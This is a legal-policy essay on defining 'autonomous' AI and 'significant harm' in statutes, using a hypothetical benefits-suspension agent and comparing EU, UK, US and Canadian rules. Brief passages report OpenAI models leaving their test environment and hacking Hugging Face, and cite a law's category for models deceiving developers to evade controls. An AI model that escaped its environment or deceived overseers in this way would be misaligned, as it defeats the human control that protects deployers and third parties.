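An auditor could check each item on the list. The list does not say how long the analysis should take, although nobody can analyse a file in three seconds. Earlier drafts also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, which would have included many systems that only advise. The regulator removed those words in 2025, so the rules may no longer cover a system whose advice is always followed, if the person following it can show some analysis. The rules apply to businesses and not to city governments, but a legislature could adopt the checklist.

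### Watching with a view to intervening

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". This definition covers a car that drives itself while its owner answers emails, but not one whose driver has to watch the road, however good the software is.

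Liability for bad driving depends on this distinction. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European technology policy think tank Interface, explains that the person in the car is not criminally liable for how it drives in self-driving mode. The manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead, and the vehicle needs official authorisation before anyone may use that mode.

The same words would work poorly in a benefits office. A driver sees the same road as the car and can brake, but an officer watching suspensions scroll past sees only a name, an amount and perhaps a reason code. The payslip that would reveal the mistake is in a file nobody has opened. The officer is still monitoring with a view to intervening, so the agent would not count as autonomous and the city would escape the duties. The working definition avoids this by treating the agent as autonomous unless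 someone has examined the decision.

The comparison shows that the working definition does not specify when a decision "takes effect". A car can hit someone within a second of a decision. If the agent decides on the 10th to suspend a payment due on the 30th, an officer has 20 days to examine the case before the claimant misses any money. A drafter could reasonably say that an examination during those 20 days happens before the decision takes effect. But if the agent immediately sends the claimant a letter alleging fraud, some of the harm occurs on the day the letter arrives.

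### Why a scale cannot replace a test of fact

Autonomy comes in degrees, so a law could measure it on a scale and apply only above a certain level. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978. Its ten levels run from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer ignores the human. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it, and at level 7 the computer acts first and then informs the human.

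SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At level 2 the driver must supervise constantly. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals, and at level 4 the car can drive under set conditions without the driver taking over.

Researchers proposed similar scales for AI agents in 2025. Interface uses five levels based on how broad the agent's tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and how much access the agent has to outside tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead bases its levels on the user's role, which changes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer as autonomy increases.

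These scales are useful for designing systems, and a legislature could use them to increase duties gradually. They are much weaker as a threshold because they classify a process by its design, regardless of whether the approver reads anything. A level 2 car, similarly, remains at level 2 when its driver falls asleep. One officer might spend 15 minutes on each suspension while another approves 200 in ten minutes. In both offices the agent waits for approval, so both arrangements are at level 5 for Sheridan and Verplank, and both officers are "approvers" for Feng and colleagues.

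Combining several features into one number also makes some systems hard to rate. The benefit agent does one kind of work in one office, which suggests a low level on Interface's scale, but nobody supervises it, which suggests a high one. Interface acknowledges that measuring the levels in practice is a key challenge and that valid benchmarks for autonomy are still an open research question.

Interface also expects levels to create good incentives. If level 5 agents faced a higher standard of care, developers might build agents at level 3 or 4 with explicit control points, such as a user's approval for payments. This is plausible, but developers could also avoid the higher standard by adding a control point that does nothing. A threshold should therefore depend on whether there is evidence that a person with the relevant information, time and authority examined the case before the decision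 took effect. The office's logs can show how long the case was open on the officer's screen and which documents the officer opened.

### The human who is there for show

If an officer spends 15 minutes examining each of the agent's 1,000 monthly suspensions, the work takes 250 hours, less than two full-time workers would do in a month. At €40 an hour, this costs the city €10,000 a month. If the officer instead approves them in batches of 200, at ten minutes a batch, the work takes 50 minutes and costs about €33. If the law treats the two arrangements alike, a city short of money will probably choose the second.

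Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for advertising that a system has a "human in the loop". They argue that the phrase makes a system sound safe without revealing what the human does. They also point to laws that create an incentive to claim human involvement. The GDPR's protections for solely automated decisions do not apply when a person takes part, and the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission later withdrew, excluded systems in which a human played a role.

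The paper makes an argument about language and does not measure how common the practice is. But it sensibly suggests checking what effect the person has on the decisions and what evidence there is for it. Experiments on how well people supervise machines give good reason not to assume that the person has an effect.

A legal definition can let employers decide for themselves whether a law applies to them, as in New York City. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to commission a bias audit of automated hiring tools, publish a summary and notify candidates. The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", but the city's rules narrowed this to tools whose score is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. An employer can therefore reason that the law does not apply because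 its recruiters consider the score along with other factors.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% had posted an audit. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that a recruiter's involvement put their tools outside the definition. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024), also concluded that the law did not clearly define which tools it covered.

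In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Weak enforcement explains part of the gap, but a definition that depends on what a recruiter was thinking makes the law harder to enforce. The law would have worked better if employers had to record why they considered themselves exempt.

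### Leaving the human out of the threshold

The EU's AI Act avoids much of this problem by making its strictest category depend on a system's purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system belongs to one of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot use that oversight as a reason for leaving the category.

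A provider can claim one exemption, for example if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or only improves work that a person has already completed. The person's role can help show that the task is that limited, but adding a requirement for human involvement is not enough to obtain the exemption. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt at all. The benefit agent evaluates claimants' finances from their personal data, so it almost certainly profiles them.

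The draft also addresses a more technical way to avoid the rules, which is to split a system into parts. Suppose the software company sold the agent as three products, one that compares payslips with claims, one that writes a summary and one that stops payments. Each might look like a modest office tool. The European Commission would assess them as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence individual decisions, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that work through linked actions. A function keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the examination of a case. A tool that converts scanned letters to a standard file format might qualify, but one that decides which letters the officer sees would not.

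The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. The consultation ran until 23 June, and the Commission was to adopt a final version after reviewing the responses, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The duties for Annex III systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

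A system's purpose is easier to check than human involvement, because a regulator can read it in the contract and the sales brochure. But a test based on purpose puts a city where officers examine every suspension in the same category as one where the agent acts alone. The first city may then see little reason to keep examining cases, unless the duties are heavier when nobody does. The best arrangement is probably to use purpose to decide which systems the law covers and autonomy to decide how strict the duties are.

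### Kim's objection to the word

Kim, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, would prefer lawmakers to stop describing AI as autonomous. Kim argues that the term confuses autonomy with automation, because people still conceive, plan and configure the process when software completes a task without direct intervention. On this view, human control remains but is spread among many people, and calling machines autonomous makes it harder to hold any of those people responsible.

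The MiDAS case supports this objection. The sentence "MiDAS accused people of fraud" sounds natural, but it leaves out everyone who wrote, coded and approved the system, including those who decided to run it without a human check.

Kim wrote in 2023 that a machine learning system cannot violate its constraints and instructions. This is true of the mathematical rules that govern its training, but AI agents do act against what people tell them, as the OpenAI models did when they left their test environment in July 2026. It may be impossible to trace every such action to a particular person's choice, but someone chose how much access to give the agent and whether to require approval, and a statute can address that choice. This is a good reason to define autonomy by what the deployer allows rather than as a quality of the machine.

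### Four versions of the benefit agent

The city could run the same software in four ways. The table shows whether each would count as solely automated or autonomous, applying the California and vehicle tests by analogy:

| Version | GDPR after SCHUFA | UK 2025 Act | California's checklist | Automated Vehicles Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nobody is watching |
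| An officer approves 200 cases in ten minutes | Very likely | Very likely | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Each suspension waits until an officer has examined it | Probably not | No | No | No |
| An officer decides from the agent's summary | If officers nearly always follow it | Depends on what officers can check | Likely, if they read nothing else | No |

All four involve an AI system under the AI Act, and all four would be high-risk under the Commission's draft.

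When **the agent acts alone**, the classification is easy, with or without an officer watching the list.

**Batch approval** is also autonomous. The officer has the legal authority to refuse but only three seconds per case, barely enough to read the claimant's name. If 4% of suspensions are wrong, a batch of 200 contains eight errors on average, and only about one batch in 3,500 contains none. An officer who approves batch after batch without changes is almost certainly letting errors through.

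The agent is not autonomous for suspensions if an officer must examine each one before it takes effect and is free to refuse it. A rule like the one proposed in Michigan, under which disagreeing required a manager's approval, would make agreeing easier than refusing. The agent makes another 19,000 decisions a month, including refusals of new claims, that take effect without anyone examining them. The law should therefore classify each type of decision separately. Otherwise the city could have officers examine the suspensions and claim that the whole agent is supervised.

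**Deciding from a summary** is the hardest version to classify. Suppose a claimant has written to explain that an employer reported the same wages twice, and the agent leaves the letter out. The summary then describes an undeclared income of €900. Even a conscientious officer who spends ten minutes on the case would suspend the payment, having seen only the agent's account of the case. This version should count as autonomous unless officers have the original documents and open them often enough to notice what the summary omits. Requiring officers to read every page would remove most of the agent's benefit, so a drafter might accept a summary for routine approvals and require officers to read the documents before stopping a payment.

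A definition along these lines could read:

> An AI system is autonomous for a type of decision if its deployer allows decisions of that type to take effect before a person with the relevant evidence, enough time and the authority to change the result has examined the individual case. Unless the deployer's records show such an examination, a regulator or court shall presume that none took place. For this purpose, "AI system" includes software that follows fixed rules. [Alternative: This Act applies to every AI system intended for use in deciding claims to public benefits, whether or not a person takes part in the decision.]

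## Defining "significant harm"

The definition of "autonomous" is too broad to trigger the duties by itself. An agent that reorders printer paper for the benefits office without asking anyone is autonomous, but it doesn't need a year-long pilot to test whether it is safe. Legislatures therefore usually limit strict duties to systems that could cause significant harm. A drafter who uses this phrase has to decide how severe and how likely the harm must be.

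### How bad and how likely

The city's agent makes 40 wrongful suspensions a month. Each costs a household €700, and one of these households may fall behind on the rent and lose its home. The city could make this harm look trivial by averaging the total loss of €28,000 over the agent's 20,000 decisions, which gives €1.40 per decision.

Likelihood is just as easy to shrink. Suppose one wrongful suspension in 100 ends in an eviction, and that the cases are independent of each other. The chance of an eviction then depends on what the assessor counts:

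| What the assessor looks at | Chance of at least one eviction |
|---|---|
| A single decision | 1 in 50,000 |
| A single wrongful suspension | 1 in 100 |
| A month of use | about 33% |
| A year of use | about 99% |

If the statutory test is whether harm is "likely", with no unit specified, the city can choose the top row. The bottom row fits the decision better because the city decides once whether to switch the agent on, not 20,000 times a month.

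The AI Act bans some manipulative systems that cause "significant harm", but elsewhere exempts systems that pose no "significant risk of harm". "Significant" describes the harm in the first phrase and the risk in the second. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so a small chance of a terrible harm can be a significant risk, and a high chance of a moderate harm might be one too. A drafter who uses the phrases interchangeably may accidentally change the scope of the law.

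### What older law already worked out

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted articles on what a state owes its neighbours when it permits a dangerous activity, such as a chemical plant near a border. According to the Commission's commentary, "significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. The harm must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, property or farming, and that effect must be measurable by objective standards.

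The articles consider likelihood and severity together, so a risk of significant harm includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster. The benefit agent poses both kinds of risk. Wrongful suspensions are nearly certain to occur, and they badly hurt the 40 households affected. A hidden fault that cut off every claimant at once is improbable but would be a disaster for the city. A law limited to either probable harms or disasters would miss one of these risks.

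English courts have defined likelihood more closely in child protection cases. Under the Children Act 1989, a court may place a child in care only if the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. In *Re H* (1996), a 15-year-old girl had accused her mother's partner of sexual abuse, a jury had acquitted him, and the local authority wanted to protect her younger sisters. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that "likely" means a real possibility, one that "cannot sensibly be ignored" given the nature and gravity of the feared harm. The harm need not be more likely than not.

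This reading suits AI agents well because it requires a lower probability when the harm is worse. A 5% chance that hundreds of families lose their income is harder to ignore than a 5% chance that some letters go out a day late.

The local authority lost *Re H* by three votes to two. The majority held that a real possibility of harm must rest on proven facts, and the trial judge only suspected that the girl was telling the truth. If a legislature copied this requirement unchanged, a regulator could prove few facts about an agent that its company had never tested. The statute could address this by treating the lack of adequate tests as a fact that supports a finding of risk.

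### A standard with factors

One way to define significant harm is to list the factors that an assessor must weigh. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) do this for the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems, because the Act itself does not define the term. The Commission took the factors by analogy from other EU law, citing the Waddenzee cockle-fishing case among its sources. A drafter could apply them to a wrongful suspension as follows:

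- Severity is the degree of harm, including the way different harms combine. Losing €700 may lead to debt, and debt to illness.
- Context and cumulative effects include the person's existing situation. A household that already owes a month's rent has less room for a mistake.
- Scale and intensity cover how many people the harm reaches and how hard it hits them. The agent wrongly suspends 480 payments a year.
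- Vulnerability matters because a harm that most people could absorb may be significant for children, older people or people with disabilities. Many claimants have no savings.
- Duration and reversibility separate lasting harm from brief harm. The Commission regards short, reversible effects as less significant unless they occur frequently.

A standard like this can cover harms that nobody foresaw when the legislature passed the law. It also covers the eviction hidden by the €1.40 average, because it directs attention to the person who suffers the loss.

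The Commission gives the factors no weights, however, so two honest assessors can apply them properly and reach opposite results. The software company's assessor might write that a suspension lasts a month, that the city repays the money and that errors affect only 0.2% of decisions. An adviser at a tenants' charity might write that the errors recur every month, affect people without savings and sometimes cause them to lose their homes. The city might not learn who was right until a court decided, perhaps years after it bought the agent.

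The treatment of likelihood creates another problem. The European Commission considers it particularly relevant whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable measures to prevent it. This makes sense for a ban, since a company that has dealt with the danger should not lose its product, but it could make a threshold for duties circular. Suppose the city employs an officer who catches 90% of wrongful suspensions, leaving four a month. If the city could then claim that the risk was no longer significant, its duty to employ the officer would end. It could dismiss the officer, and wrongful suspensions would return to 40 a month. The law should therefore measure the risk as it would be without the safeguards that the duties require.

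The guidelines also exclude harms from outside factors that the company could neither reasonably foresee nor control. The city might argue that the landlord, not the agent, evicted the family. This argument should fail because anyone who stops a household's subsistence income can foresee that the household may miss the rent.

### A list of uses

A legislature can avoid much of this argument by naming the uses it considers dangerous. Annex III of the AI Act lists them in eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. The entry on public benefits plainly includes the benefit agent, because it covers AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

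The company can learn this from the list before it writes any code, without estimating how many households might lose their homes. The list also covers systems with less obvious effects. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems include software that only flags benefit claims for an official to check for fraud, since a flag can lead to delay or suspension, and software that only grants benefits, since the authority may demand the money back after a wrong grant.

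The draft excludes tax remission from this entry because it is not a benefit or service as such, even though it may support people financially. If an agent wrongly stopped a family's €700 housing benefit, the system would be high-risk under this entry. If it wrongly cancelled a €700 tax remission for the same family, the entry would not apply, even though the family would have the same difficulty paying the rent.

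New uses cause a similar problem. The list is exhaustive, and the Commission can change it only through a formal amendment that meets conditions in the Act. If a city used an agent for a harmful purpose nobody had foreseen, that use would fall outside the list until the Commission amended it.

### The Article 6(3) exemption

A list can also include harmless systems, and Article 6(3) of the AI Act is meant to release them by exempting any listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. On the European Commission's reading, a provider qualifies by showing that the system performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves work that a person has already completed, or detects patterns in past decisions and leaves any change to proper human review. There is no separate assessment of how much harm the system could do. The exemption therefore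 depends on how much the system influences a decision, on the theory that a system with little influence can do little harm.

Under the draft, a tool that gives an official the relevant legal provisions and general guidelines may be preparatory, but a chatbot that answers the official's legal questions about a particular person's claim is high-risk because its answers can materially influence the result.

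This approach stops the software company from getting an exemption by advertising a low error rate. But influence is an imperfect substitute for harm. A separate program might sort incoming post into folders for an office where people make all the decisions. Sorting documents into categories is one of the Act's examples of a narrow procedural task. If the program files an appeal letter under "general correspondence", the claimant may miss a deadline and lose €700 a month, although the program never evaluated the claim. The Commission accepts that "certain risks might remain" in exempt systems.

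The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, so it has an obvious incentive to claim it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, kept two checks. The provider must still register an exempt system in a public EU database, though with less information than before, and must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market or into service. National authorities should be able to request that document. This is much better than New York City's hiring law, under which outsiders could not tell an exempt employer from one that was ignoring the rules.

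The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could cover less than many providers expect. The firm also gives 23 July as the deadline for comments on the draft guidelines, a month later than the date above, so the Commission seems to have extended the consultation. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026.

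### An effect on the person

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities gave the denial of a social benefit granted by law, such as housing benefit, as an example of a legal effect. Other decisions are similarly significant if they can greatly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Refusing someone credit or a job can qualify.

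Under this test, every suspension by the benefit agent counts, whether correct or not, because it changes what the city legally owes a claimant. The test doesn't require knowing the error rate in advance, which is an advantage for a precautionary duty because the error rate is one of the things an assessment is meant to establish. The average of €1.40 is irrelevant because the test applies to one person and one decision at a time.

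The drawback of this simplicity is that the legal half of the test has no minimum size. Reducing a benefit by €2 has a legal effect, just as stopping it does. The other half requires a minimum effect but doesn't clearly define how to measure it. The authorities thought that targeted advertising usually falls below this minimum, but that repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty might not. A company would need to know a lot about its audience to apply this distinction.

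The test also covers only decisions, but an agent does many other things. Suppose the agent writes to a claimant's employer to verify wages and mentions that the city suspects fraud. The claimant may lose their job, even though the agent has not decided anything about the benefit. Or suppose the agent puts a difficult claim at the back of the queue each morning for six weeks. The claimant goes without money, and the city can say it has not yet made a decision. A law on AI agents should therefore cover the effects of a system's actions and omissions as well as its decisions.

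### A number

Several American states define the harm in figures. Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model (one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power) will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

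- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same figures and three kinds of conduct. Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies* reports that an earlier version referred to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It brought some key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027. An Illinois law with a virtually identical definition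 takes effect the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

When the legislature defines significant harm with a number, it takes responsibility for a political choice that assessors would otherwise make in private. Other states can easily copy the number, so a developer can prepare for three states at once. A numerical threshold also keeps minor cases from overwhelming a small regulator.

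But these numbers set only how severe the harm must be. How likely it must be depends on the words "foreseeable" and "material", so a developer that considers a billion-dollar accident too remote to be material can conclude that there is no catastrophic risk. The law must also define which losses count as damage. New York specifies that a fall in the value of shares is not damage to property, because otherwise a failed product launch that lowered a company's share price might qualify as a catastrophe.

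The second item on the list also makes human oversight part of the definition of harm. The European Parliament's 2020 resolution on liability similarly made the significance of a risk depend partly on the system's autonomy. This could let a developer avoid its duties by pointing to an employee who was nominally watching, as a weak definition of "autonomous" would. Losing one's savings is just as harmful when someone was watching, so it is better to address oversight only in the definition of "autonomous".

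A more practical weakness is that an AI agent can break into another company without reaching any of SB 53's reporting thresholds. The law did not cover the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and its author, Scott Wiener, called the omission a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require a death, a bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

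OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. On 18 November the state recommended broader incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). A threshold high enough to exclude trivial events will also exclude near misses, which often provide a warning before serious harm occurs.

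California's figures were not meant for a benefits office and would fit one badly. The agent's wrongful suspensions, at €28,000 a month, would take almost 3,000 years to reach a billion dollars, treating euros and dollars as equal. Even then they might not count, because they would not arise from a single incident. MiDAS would also have fallen far short, since the refunds that followed the 2017 reviews came to about 2% of a billion dollars.

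Any fixed sum, even a much lower one, fails to reflect that the same loss does more harm to a poorer household. With a threshold of €1,000 per person, the suspension of a €700 monthly benefit would count only in its second month, when the rent might already be overdue. A threshold set as a share of income works better. Losing €700 takes half the income of a household living on €1,400 a month, but only a tenth of the income of one living on €7,000. This approach would be practical for benefits, because the city already holds income data on its claimants, but much less practical for an agent whose operator knows nothing about the people the agent affects.

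### Small losses and many people

Suppose a rounding error makes the agent underpay 14,000 households by €2 a month. The total is €28,000, the same amount the 40 wrongful suspensions withhold. Anyone who looks only at the total would treat the two faults alike, although a household loses only €2 a month through the rounding error and may lose its home through a suspension.

The European Commission would probably not call the rounding error significant harm. It considers the number of people affected, but it requires the effects on individuals to always be "material and significant". This requirement prevents a company from falling under the strictest rules just because it has many customers. But it also lets the city keep €336,000 a year that belongs to its poorest residents, who are unlikely to sue over €2.

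A separate rule for total losses would cover this case, but it should require the losses to have the same cause. Any large office makes thousands of unrelated slips over the years, and if they were all added up, every system would eventually count as dangerous. "Same cause" is also clearer than California's "single incident". The findings that MiDAS made in Michigan from one set of logic trees clearly had a common cause, but a lawyer could have described them as a single incident or as tens of thousands.

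Small harms can also accumulate for one person. If the agent pays a claimant five days late once, the claimant may only have to borrow from a friend. If it pays late every month, the claimant may incur an overdraft fee each time, and the landlord may eventually stop tolerating late rent. An assessor who examines each payment separately will find no significant harm. The law should require the assessor to consider the combined harm to each person over a period, such as a year.

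### Rights that have no price

Now suppose the agent asks claimants born abroad for extra documents twice as often as it asks other claimants with similar files. Everyone sends the documents and receives the full amount on time. The financial loss is close to zero, but the city has treated people unequally because of where they were born, which is a wrong in itself under discrimination law.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are inconsistent about how serious harm to fundamental rights must be. They count a system as high-risk if it seriously endangers people's health or safety, or if it has "an adverse impact on fundamental rights". On a literal reading, any adverse impact on rights is enough. The chapter on Annex III refers instead to a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, which suggests that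 the risk to rights must also be significant.

A sensible definition would name a few wrongs that always count as significant harm, such as discrimination and a false accusation of fraud, and count other impacts on rights only if they are large enough. Counting every impact would cover too much, since almost anything a benefits office does with a file touches someone's privacy. But if the size test applied to every impact, the city could argue that a little discrimination is acceptable. Although the named wrongs can't be expressed in money, a regulator can still measure them, for example by counting how often the agent asks each group for extra documents.

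### Five harms under four tests

The table applies the four approaches to harms that a city's agents might cause. It leaves out the limits on which organisations each law covers, and it uses the Commission's factors outside the ban they were written for.

| Harm | Factors | Annex III entry on benefits | Legal or similarly significant effect | California's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 households wrongly lose €700 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
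| 14,000 households each lose €2 | Probably not | Yes | Yes, since each loses part of a legal entitlement | No |
| An agent wrongly cancels a €700 tax remission | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The agent tells an employer about a suspicion of fraud | Yes, if the claimant loses the job | Yes | Doubtful, since there may be no decision | No |
| The agent asks people born abroad for more documents | Uncertain | Yes | Perhaps, as discrimination | No |

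Annex III does well here mainly because the table covers a benefits system. The answers in that column could be very different for an agent that manages social media accounts or rents out flats. Annex III also gives a single yes for the whole system and doesn't identify which harms the city should worry about, so the city would still need another test when it assesses the risk.

The effect on the person is probably the best starting point for a general law. This test covers a household that loses its home without requiring anyone to predict how many others will. It needs three additions: a rule for small losses with a common cause, a short list of wrongs that always count, and coverage of actions that are not formal decisions. The Commission's factors can then help with the cases in between. Likelihood should follow the English reading and be measured over a year of use, assuming the safeguards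 the law requires are absent.

This threshold is low, so some systems that never hurt anyone will meet it. That seems acceptable if the consequence is a duty to assess and supervise. A legislature that wanted to ban systems or punish their makers should set a higher threshold.

A definition along these lines could read:

> Harm is significant if an AI system's decisions, actions or omissions have a real and more than minor adverse effect on a person's health, home, livelihood or legal rights, or if smaller losses from the same cause together exceed [amount] in a year; discrimination and a false accusation of wrongdoing are always significant. A system poses a risk of significant harm if there is a real possibility that a year of its intended use, without the safeguards this Act requires, would cause such harm to anyone, and the graver the harm, the smaller the possibility that is enough.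 [Alternative: Harm is significant if it costs any person more than [percentage] of a month's income, or costs all affected persons together more than [amount] in a year.]

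## Requiring and judging a risk assessment before use

The benefit agent is autonomous and poses a risk of significant harm, so it meets both conditions for the duties. The first duty applies before the agent handles any claims. The software company and the city must find out what could go wrong, reduce the risk, and decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. Several laws already require something like this. They differ mainly in how they treat questions that nobody can answer yet and in whether anyone outside the project can block it.

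### The steps in order

Most methods follow roughly the same sequence. For the benefit agent it would look like this:

1. Describe the task and the agent's powers. The city lists everything the agent is able to do, including things it has no plans to use, such as editing closed files.
2. Identify who can be harmed. Besides claimants, this includes their children and anyone else who depends on the payment.
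3. Estimate how severe and how likely each harm is.
4. Test the agent on cases for which officers have already worked out the right answer.
5. Add safeguards.
6. Judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.
7. Decide whether to launch the agent, run a pilot, change the design or drop the project.
8. Record the evidence, the decision and the name of whoever made it.
9. Repeat the affected steps whenever the agent, its powers or its surroundings change.

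The AI Act sets an order of preference for the safeguards. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, a provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it must then control the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give the deployer information and, if needed, training.

Suppose 15 of the agent's 40 wrongful suspensions a month happen because a claimant did not answer a letter. The company can prevent these by no longer letting the agent suspend anyone for not replying, which MiDAS treated as fraud. For the other 25, the city could warn the claimant and wait ten days before stopping the payment. If 15 of those 25 claimants send the missing document in time, 10 wrongful suspensions a month remain.

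The safeguards have removed three quarters of the errors, but the remaining 10 a month add up to 120 a year. If one in 100 of these still ends in an eviction, the chance that at least one family loses its home during the year is about 70%. No test can show whether that risk is acceptable. Article 9 requires a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who judges it. In practice the provider does, because it has the duty to manage the risk.

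### How existing laws divide the work

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must consider known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and later add what it learns from the system's use. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. But the duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If the city has too few staff to answer calls from people who have lost their benefits, the company can leave that problem out of its risk assessment.

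A separate duty on some deployers partly fills this gap. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 27*, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The city would have to describe:

- the process in which it will use the agent
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the agent is likely to affect
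- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The city must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products. But Article 27 does not require the city to find the risk acceptable or to wait for the regulator's answer. The city could write that about 40 households a month will wrongly lose their income, describe its complaints line, submit the form and switch the agent on. In similar cases, it may also rely on an assessment the provider has already done, so it could miss the same risks the provider missed.

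Canada's federal government ties the assessment much more closely to its consequences. Its rules bind federal departments, not cities, but they are a useful model. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the rules apply even when an officer makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid them by adding a person to approve the system's output.

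The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its version of April 2023, attached these requirements to them:

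| Level | Score | Review by outside experts | Who makes the final decision in a case | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | The system may | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

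A department could replace the expert review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, kept the rule that a person makes the final decision at the two higher levels. It also proposed that a senior official approve systems at the two lower levels, and that the experts review the assessment as well as the system. The government's *Progress on AI in government* reports that amendments in June 2025 strengthened senior-level accountability and improved testing. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for adapting American risk guidance to Canada.

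The boundary between Levels II and III matters most for an autonomous system, because the benefit agent could carry out suspensions at Level II but only propose them at Level III. Suppose the agent scores 95 points, or 56%, which is Level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The agent then has about 81 points, or 48%, and seems to drop to Level II. The department can earn some of those safeguard points with audit trails and privacy measures, which don't make a suspension more likely to be right. A drafter who copies the Canadian model should therefore set the level from the score before the deduction.

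Unlike these three sets of rules, the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) puts a lot of weight on whether to build the system at all. It is a method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, published by the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation. Its four elements are an analysis of the system's context, consultation with the people affected, the assessment itself, and a plan to reduce the harm.

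The analysis includes HUDERIA's "zero questions", such as whether existing methods would solve the problem better and whether there are enough staff to manage the risks. A city that answered them honestly might find that simpler claim forms would save as much as the agent. The questions address Kaminski's complaint that risk regulation typically assumes people will use the technology.
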